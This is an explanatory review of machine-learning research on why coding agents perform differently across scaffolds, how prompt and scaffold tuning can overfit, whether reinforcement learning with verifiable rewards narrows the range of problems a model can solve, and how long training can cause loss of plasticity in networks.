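SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode, below its base model's 18.4%, mainly because OpenCode could not read the format of its tool calls. A scaffold such as OpenCode searches the model's output for these calls, which are structured requests to open a file or run a command. Most of SWE-Lego's attempts contained no usable call, so even a correct idea for repairing the software would have had no effect. The low score is therefore poor evidence that SWE-Lego had become worse at programming.

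SERA and Nex-N1 were trained with a context length, the amount of text a model can process at once, of 32,768 tokens (short pieces of text). Claude Code's fixed output limit is 32,000 tokens, so if the scaffold reserves all of that space for the reply, only 768 tokens remain for the instructions and the code. Requests failed until Thangarajah and colleagues extended the models' context length. The table shows the scores after this change.

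Thangarajah and colleagues think that much of the remaining gap comes from planning. They define explicit planning as writing a plan before changing any code. Implicit planning covers the habits that guide each step, such as when to stop exploring and start editing, or what to do after an error. They hypothesize that fine-tuning teaches a model the planning habits of one scaffold, which suit another scaffold less well.

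Some evidence suggests that training changes an agent's habits in scaffold-specific ways. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports on RL inside two scaffolds. With OpenHands, the share of tool calls that used terminal commands to inspect files fell from 20.1% to 9.7% as the model turned to a dedicated viewing tool. With Claude Code, use of the dedicated file tools fell from 37.8% to 32.0%. These figures describe behaviour during training and do not show that the new habits cause failures in another scaffold.

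Thangarajah and colleagues first tested their hypothesis by asking Nebius and Nex-N1 to write a plan before starting work. This raised their scores in Claude Code and OpenCode by 1.8 to 2.4 points. In OpenCode, Nebius improved from 35.8% to 38.0%, which closed only a small part of the 13.9-point gap between OpenCode and OpenHands.

They then gave plans to another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, in Claude Code. It solved 42.8% of the problems without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with a plan from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers note that the 15-point gain from Sonnet's plans is larger than SWE-Lego's 8.4-point drop between OpenHands and Claude Code. The experiment shows that good plans help, but it doesn't show that poor planning caused the drop, because a stronger model's plan can include part of the solution, such as which file contains the fault. The planner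 also had up to 500 turns to explore the software before Qwen3-Coder began its 100 turns of work.

The researchers ran a more direct test by fine-tuning Qwen3-Coder on 576 successful attempts by another model, GLM-4.7, in Claude Code. The training data included both the plan and the work that followed in each attempt. The researchers then tested the fine-tuned model in three scaffolds.

| Scaffold | No plan, before → after training | Own plan, before → after training |
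|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code (used in training) | 42.8 → 52.8 | 48.2 → 55.8 |
| OpenCode | 46.0 → 47.6 | 47.4 → 49.4 |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4 → 39.2 | 37.2 → 42.4 |

Some of the improvement transferred to the unfamiliar scaffolds. The reported gains are 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-swe-agent, but those figures compare the trained model using a plan with the untrained model working without one. When both models plan, the gains are 2.0 and 5.2 points, compared with 7.6 in Claude Code. The training was intended to make the model more portable, but it still helped most in Claude Code, which supplied the examples. Without plans, the gap between the best and worst scaffold grew from 10.6 to 13.6 points after training.

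A version trained only on the planning phase solved 53.8% of the problems in Claude Code without writing a plan. Thangarajah and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned to plan implicitly. However, the planning phase included exploring the software with Claude Code's tools, so the model may also have learned how to use those tools. They acknowledge that their experiments do not fully separate the effects of planning from those of tool formats, turn handling and context management. Planning may explain part of the gap, but the evidence for the format and context-length failures is more direct.

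### How much does the scaffold matter for recent models?

Other recent models depend less on the choice of scaffold. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in each of the other two. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. The largest difference between scaffolds was 8 points, far smaller than most of those for the fine-tuned models above.

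With only 50 tasks, however, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 0 to 18 points. Some of the paper's percentages also don't match its counts of solved tasks. By those counts, the largest difference is 10 points.

The two comparisons also used different scaffolds and tasks. Vats and Golev used nearly identical instructions in all three scaffolds, none of which was as minimal as mini-swe-agent. A strong model can still do well with a minimal scaffold, though. Thangarajah and colleagues mention that a frontier model has solved more than 74% of SWE-bench problems with mini-swe-agent.

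Even when pass rates are similar, the scaffold can affect token use and how models fail. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The models ran out of time more often in OpenCode, while in OpenHands-SDK they sometimes submitted plausible but wrong solutions.

### Scaffolds can overfit too

An agent can become too specialised even if its model's weights never change. Developers now use language models to automatically improve an agent's scaffold (its prompts, tools and code). The optimising program tries a set of tasks, examines the failures, revises the scaffold, and repeats. The revised scaffold may contain advice that helps only with those tasks.

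Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites an agent's prompt. On the 12 tasks that guided the rewriting, the agent's success rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. With ten new tasks added, it scored 54.5% on the full set, compared with 56.8% for the original agent. The prompt had grown from five lines to 103, and much of the new text consisted of lessons about particular tasks.

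The revised and original agents differ by only one success in 44 attempts on the full set. The difference is larger on the new tasks, where the published percentages imply that the revised agent succeeded in seven of its 20 attempts and the original in ten, but the sample is still small. The researchers work for a company whose own optimisation method performed best in the comparison. Another method, Meta Harness, made general repairs to the scaffold's code, and its agent scored 68.2% on the full set. Automatic tuning therefore does not always specialise an agent to the first tasks.

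In a larger test, tuning did not change the average score on new tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tuned scaffolds on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, chose the best version using another ten, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after tuning. The researchers describe this as severe overfitting, but when they tuned and tested on the same tasks, with automatic checks to guide the changes, the average score on a single attempt rose by only 2.1 points. Because there was little improvement to lose, the results are better evidence that tuning failed to help than that it made the agents narrow.

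The same researchers obtained much larger gains by tuning a separate scaffold for each of 25 games in ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to discover the rules by playing. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score was 77.5, compared with 43.3 for repeated attempts in a fixed scaffold. The researchers intended each scaffold to be specialised, and they did not test whether one tuned for one game worked in another.

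A scaffold can also become too specialised to the model used during tuning. *AutoSaddler* (2026) tested scaffolds tuned by Claude Opus 4.6 with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Without a step that selected changes likely to generalise, the tuned scaffolds scored 26.9% on average, compared with 30.0% for the original. With that step, they outperformed the original by 5.6 points.

Other results are more encouraging. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports gains of 2.3 to 10.1 points when a tuned scaffold ran with five other model configurations. These gains were on the benchmark used for tuning, so they show that the scaffold could work with other models, but not that it could handle new kinds of task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) does test new tasks, and reports improvements on two coding benchmarks after tuning on a third. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report improvements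 on several new benchmarks. They compared successful and failed attempts at the same task to find useful corrections, then kept those that did not depend on the original solution.

### Overfitting to a few kinds of instruction

Models can also overfit to the kinds of instruction they practise. IFEval, which several of the forgetting studies used, tests instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required format. It contains 25 types of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). A model that does well on these may still struggle with others.

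*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, which tests models on 58 types of constraint they had not seen before. It concludes that most models overfit to a small set of constraints and have difficulty generalising to new ones. *LIFT* (2026) describes IFBench as a way to counter overfitting to IFEval.

IFBench is harder than IFEval, so a lower score on it doesn't by itself show overfitting. Researchers can distinguish overfitting from the difference in difficulty by training a model on some types of constraint and comparing how much it improves on those types with how much it improves on others.

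If a base model's high IFEval score partly reflects overfitting to the benchmark's 25 instruction types, a drop in that score after fine-tuning may overstate how much general instruction-following ability the model has lost.

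## Does reinforcement learning narrow the range of problems a model can solve?

Reinforcement learning can reduce the share of problems a model solves when given many attempts, even while it raises the share solved on the first attempt. The reduction ranges from under one percentage point to more than 20, depending partly on how long training lasts and how researchers test for it.

If the base model in the earlier two-problem example instead solves each problem only 5% of the time, its pass@1 is 0.05 and its pass@100 is about 0.99. The trained model still solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other, so its pass@1 is 0.45 and its pass@100 is about 0.50. The trained model scores higher with up to 13 attempts, and the base model scores higher with 14 or more. Researchers call this switch a crossover.

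In practice, they generate n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include no correct one. The estimates are then averaged over all problems.

### Base models overtake their trained versions

The best-known evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program marks each answer right or wrong.

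| Task | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (k = 1), but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. A seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had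 missed.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find solutions more efficiently but does not teach it new ways to reason. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH. Each cell below gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

| Training steps | Training problems | New Omni-MATH problems | MATH500 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
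| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

On new Omni-MATH problems, the first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, all six finished slightly above the base model's pass@256 on MATH500, and three did so on the new Omni-MATH problems. The base model therefore does not always overtake the RLVR-trained model by k = 256.

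### How entropy collapses

Part of the cause is entropy collapse, in which a model comes to put nearly all its probability on a few outputs. A policy's entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability over its options:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

Four equally likely options give an entropy of 1.39. If one option has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17.

Training lowers entropy through a feedback loop. The model samples a few answers to a problem, often eight, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Because probabilities must add to 1, other answers become less likely, including correct ones that the model did not sample. The model samples those alternatives less often in later rounds. A solution with probability 1% has a 7.7% chance of appearing among eight attempts, but at 0.1% the chance is only 0.8%. A solution that never appears cannot receive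 a reward, so nothing in the training restores its probability.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked this process in 11 base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance. They found that a simple formula fitted the relationship between the two:

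$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where R is accuracy on test problems, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. With invented values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, accuracy would be 0.33 at an entropy of 1 and 0.44 at an entropy of 0.5. It could not exceed b − a, or 0.50, which it would reach when the entropy ran out.

That limit applies to ordinary training runs with nothing to keep entropy up. Rewarding an answer that is already likely lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare one raises it. When Cui and colleagues restricted the updates that lowered entropy the most, the models scored higher. The formula describes average accuracy, so it does not show that any particular problem became unsolvable.

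The loss of variety is greatest in the setting used for training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy fell faster on prompts from the training domain than on others.

However, low entropy does not explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, which makes sampling more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

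### How learning one problem can harm another

A model that always gives the same correct solution still solves the problem, so entropy collapse alone doesn't necessarily make any problem unsolvable. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that if each problem had its own policy, exact RL updates would never reduce the chance of solving any of them. This proof doesn't cover language models, because they use the same weights for every problem.

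Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, examined the resulting interference. When a model trains on answer y to problem x, the log-probability of answer y′ to another problem x′ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x'),$$

where η is the learning rate and A is the advantage. The product of the two gradients measures how much the answers depend on the same weights in the same way, like the overlap between inputs in the two-weight model. If it is negative, reinforcing a correct answer to one problem makes a correct answer to the other less likely.

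The researchers trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a Llama model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. As training went on, the models assigned less and less probability to correct answers that their base models had produced. After about 300 steps, average pass@256 fell below that of the base models. Results tended to improve on problems whose correct answers had been likely from the start and to worsen on those whose correct answers had been unlikely. Across three models and four tests, GRPO lowered pass@k at large k in 10 of 12 cases. The largest fall was the Llama model's on AIME 2025, from 48.2% to 25.3%.

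RL can favor a method that works well on the training problems but is less accurate on others. Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, and RL gradually made the model use it for almost all problems. Code had been more accurate on the Minerva benchmark, so the model could no longer solve some problems there that it had been able to solve before.

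The usual KL penalty does little to prevent this narrowing, because KL(new‖base) hardly penalises a policy for dropping an answer that the base model sometimes gave. Yue and colleagues found that adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the penalty to KL(base‖new) and trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong. Their models beat the base model's pass@k at large k in nine of 12 cases, while models trained with GRPO did so in two.

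Liu argues that some loss is unavoidable. In his mathematical model, RL moves probability among strategies that each apply to many problems. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any change that raises pass@1 must make at least one problem less likely to be solved. If one strategy works at least as well as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it without this loss. The theorem also assumes that each strategy has a fixed success rate on each problem, so training can change how often the model uses a strategy but not how well it carries the strategy out. Liu's conclusion that RL cannot widen a model's range depends on this assumption.

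### Lucky guesses and other testing problems

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such luck makes base models look more capable than they are. They used another language model to check the written reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On this measure, an RL-trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

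Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain every crossover. For each model, Yue and colleagues read every solution that reached the right answer on the GSM8K questions the model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. Base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test, as a solution must.

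A related objection is that pass@k at large k gives credit for abilities too unreliable to use. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. In the example with two problems, the base model covers both at a threshold of 1% and neither at 10%, while the trained model covers one at either threshold. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

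$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\,d\tau.$$

At k = 256, the average threshold in this weighting is only about 0.4%.

More recent tests suggest that rewarding correct answers may not generally improve reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether cutting a model's written reasoning short changed its answer, and whether an outside checker could recover the answer from the reasoning. RLVR did not generally improve either measure, and the checker's ability to recover the answer got worse on 17 tasks. Models could solve many of the tasks without writing out any reasoning, so their accuracy could rise without the reasoning getting better.

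Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes inside a one-billion-parameter model at 13 points in its training. They trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning errors from the model's internal activity. The classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This supports the view that RLVR mainly changes which solutions the model prefers, though the evidence covers one small model and one aspect of reasoning.

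Some crossovers may also come from chance or from the test's length limit. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) required strong statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead at some k and behind at a larger one. At the usual limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one of nine published models met this standard, and it did so narrowly. None met it after a correction for the number of tests. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used.

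An answer that hits the length limit usually counts as wrong, and base models tend to write longer answers. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit it in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, DeepScaleR. Yang then raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 new competition problems. Base models now clearly overtook two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, at between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two trained models with seven billion parameters showed no clear loss in up to 128 attempts.

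### Can reinforcement learning also add abilities?

*ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged RL, replied differently to Yue and colleagues. According to Wen and colleagues, its researchers suspected that earlier experiments had trained in only one domain and had stopped before real exploration could begin. *ProRL* reported new patterns of reasoning after longer training but acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

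Yang confirmed a crossover in two models, including the ProRL model, so prolonged training did not prevent narrowing in competition mathematics. The effect varied by problem. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while the ProRL model solved the first in 105 and the second in none.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, provide evidence that training can make more problems unsolvable for a model than it makes solvable. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number stopped being solvable. Some of the apparent gains are probably luck, because a model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

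Chen and colleagues ran a more convincing experiment, in which they trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. GRPO's standard formula skips such problems, so the researchers instead made the failed answers less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably high enough that pass@256 is already close to 1, so more training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256 but can still harm other problems. Ordinary training lowered pass@256 when it went on too long. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

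Improving existing skills can also let a model solve new problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it will solve the problem in about 0.08% of attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, that figure rises to about 36%. The model can now solve a problem that it would probably not have solved once in 256 attempts before, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

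Learning from another model's solutions can widen the range more directly. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on answers from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved far more problems than its base model, however many attempts per problem they allowed. Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, a form of RL, and separately with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then tested the results on 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts per problem and were still behind at 4,096, while the SFT version stayed ahead of the base model throughout. RL's advantage in preserving unrelated skills does not guarantee that a model keeps its full range on the task it trains for.

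### Lost ability or less frequent use?

For most problems, RLVR changes how often the model uses an ability it already had. Yang found that the losses at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model sometimes solved and the trained model never did. Many other problems of similar difficulty became several times easier.

On problems it could no longer solve, the trained model nearly always finished its answer in the required format but kept reaching the same wrong result. Even when Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning to continue from, it failed on most of these problems. The model therefore could not use the ability in practice, though training had not necessarily erased it.

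The narrowing matters little to someone who asks a question once and reads one answer. In the example with two problems, that person's chance of success rises from 5% to 45%. The narrowing matters more when a system can make many attempts and check them automatically, such as by running tests on a program or verifying a proof with software. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the harm occurs on problems where the model can produce a correct answer but is more likely to give a different one. Repeated attempts and search are most useful on these problems.

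A narrower range can also limit later training, because GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong. But a base model's wider range is less useful without a reliable checker, since one correct answer among 200 is hard to pick out. Pass@100 is therefore the better metric for a developer who will generate and test 100 programs, while pass@1 is better for one who will use the first answer.

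## Can long training make a network worse at learning anything new?

Long training can cause loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning new things even if it keeps its old skills. In reinforcement learning (RL), this can happen even when the environment never changes. The evidence in language models is newer and comes mostly from small models.

Researchers measure plasticity in different ways. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some test how well a network can fit new training data, while others test how well it then performs on unseen data. A network that memorised its new examples would pass the first test but could still fail the second.

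### A decline over thousands of tasks

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained an image network on thousands of small tasks in a row. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder over time, so falling accuracy meant the network was learning less well. Its accuracy reached up to 88% on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th it was close to or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only simple rules.

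In a second experiment, the researchers gave a larger network five new classes of image at a time, until it had 100. After each addition, they compared it with a fresh network trained on the same classes. The older network did better at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes and finished with 5% lower accuracy. It kept training on the old classes too, so forgetting does not explain the gap.

### Three changes inside the network

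One proposed cause is that some of the network's units stop responding. A ReLU, a common type of unit, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If training pushes the total below zero for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then don't affect the loss, so the gradient for those weights is zero and gradient descent doesn't update them.

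Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call such units dormant. They divide each unit's average activity by the average for its layer:

$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\,|h_k(x)|},$$

where h_i(x) is the output of unit i for input x, and H is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold, such as 0 or 0.1. In a layer of four units with average activities of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the scores are also 3, 1, 0 and 0, so half the layer is dormant. When Sokar and colleagues removed dormant units during training, the agents performed as well as before, so those units had contributed little to the agents' play.

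Weights also tend to grow during training, and researchers track this growth with the weights' average absolute size. As weights grow, each update becomes relatively smaller. A change of 0.01 alters a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 1 by only 1%. The relative change matters especially in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the units' activity so that doubling all the weights that feed into such a layer leaves its output the same. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the learning rate again can restore many of the conditions that help a network learn new features early in training.

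Finally, the activity of a network's units can collapse into a few independent patterns. If two units always rise and fall together, the second gives later layers no extra information. To measure this, Dohare and colleagues record the units' activity for many inputs and compute its singular values, which give the strength of each independent pattern. They then find the smallest number of patterns that make up more than 99% of the total strength, and call this number the stable rank. If the singular values are 10, 5, 5 and 5, the stable rank is 4. If they are 24.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, it is 1, even though the layer has the same number of units.

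These measurements often change as plasticity falls, but those changes may be symptoms rather than causes. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have not clearly identified the causal mechanisms. In their experiments with the RL algorithm PPO, the amount of randomness in the agent's actions significantly affected how much plasticity it lost.

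### Too much training on early experience

An RL agent can also become worse at learning later if it trains too much on its first experiences. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues named this the primacy bias in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run with SAC, an algorithm that stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly. In one version, the agent collected 100 data points and trained on them for 100,000 updates before normal training resumed. It had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

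In a second experiment, an agent collected enough useful experience but could not learn from it. It made nine updates per step instead of the usual one and performed badly. When the researchers gave its replay buffer to a fresh agent, the fresh agent quickly approached the best possible performance, so poor data was not the cause.

Nikishin and colleagues attribute the problem to overfitting. According to *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the cause is instead an agent's inflated estimates of how much reward its actions will bring. These estimates can grow out of control early in training, when the agent has tried only a few of the possible actions, and training a network to match very large targets is known to cause severe loss of plasticity.

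### Why a fixed environment can be enough

Many demonstrations of plasticity loss change the task repeatedly, which might seem to make them irrelevant to an agent that stays in one environment. In RL, however, the training data and targets change even when the environment does not. The data changes because a new policy leads the agent into different situations. The targets change because many algorithms train a network partly on its own predictions. In DQN, the target for an action is

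$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where r is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the network's estimate of the future reward from action a′ in the next situation s′, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose an action earns nothing at once but makes it possible to earn 1 point on the next move, and γ is 0.9. While the network still expects nothing from the next move, the target is 0. Once it has learned to expect the point, the target becomes 0.9, although the game is the same.

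*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) gives a simple demonstration of plasticity loss using the Atari game Up'n Down. The researchers saved an agent's policy every 10 million frames and calculated the rewards each policy would go on to earn from different situations. They then trained a network to predict these rewards for one policy after another, so its task kept changing although the game stayed the same.

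Sokar and colleagues tested whether changing data or changing targets caused more units to go dormant. They trained DQN agents on a fixed set of recorded games, so that only the targets changed, and dormant units still accumulated. When they fixed the targets as well, the number of dormant units fell. In an image classifier, the number also fell over time with fixed labels, but rose when the researchers kept shuffling the labels. The changing targets therefore seem to be the main cause of dormancy.

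They also trained two networks on the same new task, imitating a successful agent. One network was fresh, and the other came from an agent and had many dormant units. The fresh network kept improving, while the old one got worse. This is more direct evidence of lost plasticity than a count of dormant units.

Dohare and colleagues used PPO to teach a simulated ant-like robot to walk, holding the floor's friction constant for 50 million steps. Performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, and its stable rank had fallen sharply. PPO also failed when the friction changed every 2 million steps, but the constant-friction result shows that this failure can occur without any change in the environment.

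This experiment measured a collapse on the original task and did not measure whether the network learned a new one more slowly. The researchers infer a loss of plasticity from the ant's failure to relearn how to walk and from changes inside the network. Training settings also matter, since a specially tuned optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes) made PPO's failure less severe in the version with changing friction.

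### Resetting parts of the network

If old weights prevent an agent from learning, replacing some of them with new random values may help. Nikishin and colleagues did this periodically but kept the replay buffer, so the agent could relearn from its past experience. The table gives interquartile mean scores.

| Algorithm and tests | Part reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 layers | 0.380 | 0.478 |
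| SAC, simulated robots | Whole network | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | Last 3 of 7 layers | 569 | 762 |

Resets made little difference on tasks the agent already learned reliably, such as making a simulated cheetah run. Emptying the replay buffer as well badly hurt performance, because the agent lost the experience it needed to recover.

Other methods reset only the units that the network hardly uses. ReDo, from Sokar and colleagues, gives dormant units new incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output changes little or not at all. On 17 Atari games, it prevented the drop in performance that otherwise came with more updates per step.

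Continual backpropagation, from Dohare and colleagues, replaces a few units throughout training. It keeps a running estimate of each unit's usefulness, based on the unit's activity and the size of its outgoing weights:

$$u_i\leftarrow 0.99\,u_i+0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k|w_{ik}|.$$

The algorithm resets the least useful units but spares recently reset ones, which have not had time to become useful. In the experiment with 100 image classes, it replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. This closed the gap between the older network and a fresh one. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the ant improving throughout the 50 million steps.

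Dohare and colleagues conclude that only algorithms that keep adding random variation can maintain plasticity indefinitely, but their own results are less clear-cut. In the experiment on telling two kinds of object apart, a penalty on large weights kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks without any added randomness. With the ant, the penalty alone reduced the collapse but kept the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour.

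### Tests in language models

A language model normally learns to predict the next word from a fixed mixture of text, so its targets do not shift as they do in RL. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, nevertheless found plasticity loss in models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy so that Vietnamese stayed new to the main model.

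In the larger models, training on other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn. Later, more training made it harder. The decline began immediately after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. The researchers describe the effect as relatively small, and differences between the languages often obscured it. They estimate when it begins with the formula

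$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269},$$

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out the table that represents individual tokens, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a one-billion-parameter model, and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. These predictions go far beyond the largest model tested, and some of the tested models did not fit the curve well.

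The three smallest models also became worse at learning Vietnamese when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages instead of switching between them. After 475 billion tokens of the mixture, the 27-million-parameter model was worse at learning Vietnamese than at the first test. When the languages alternated, this happened after 320 billion tokens. Changing targets can thus speed up plasticity loss, but the loss can also occur without them.

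No internal measurement consistently tracked the decline. In the 12-million-parameter model, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, but learning kept getting worse. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, just as plasticity was starting to fall.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining, the initial training on general text, can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, from different stages of pretraining to follow instructions, using the best learning rate for each version.

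Before fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on several reasoning and question-answering tests. It then performed only as well as a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers did not find this effect in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

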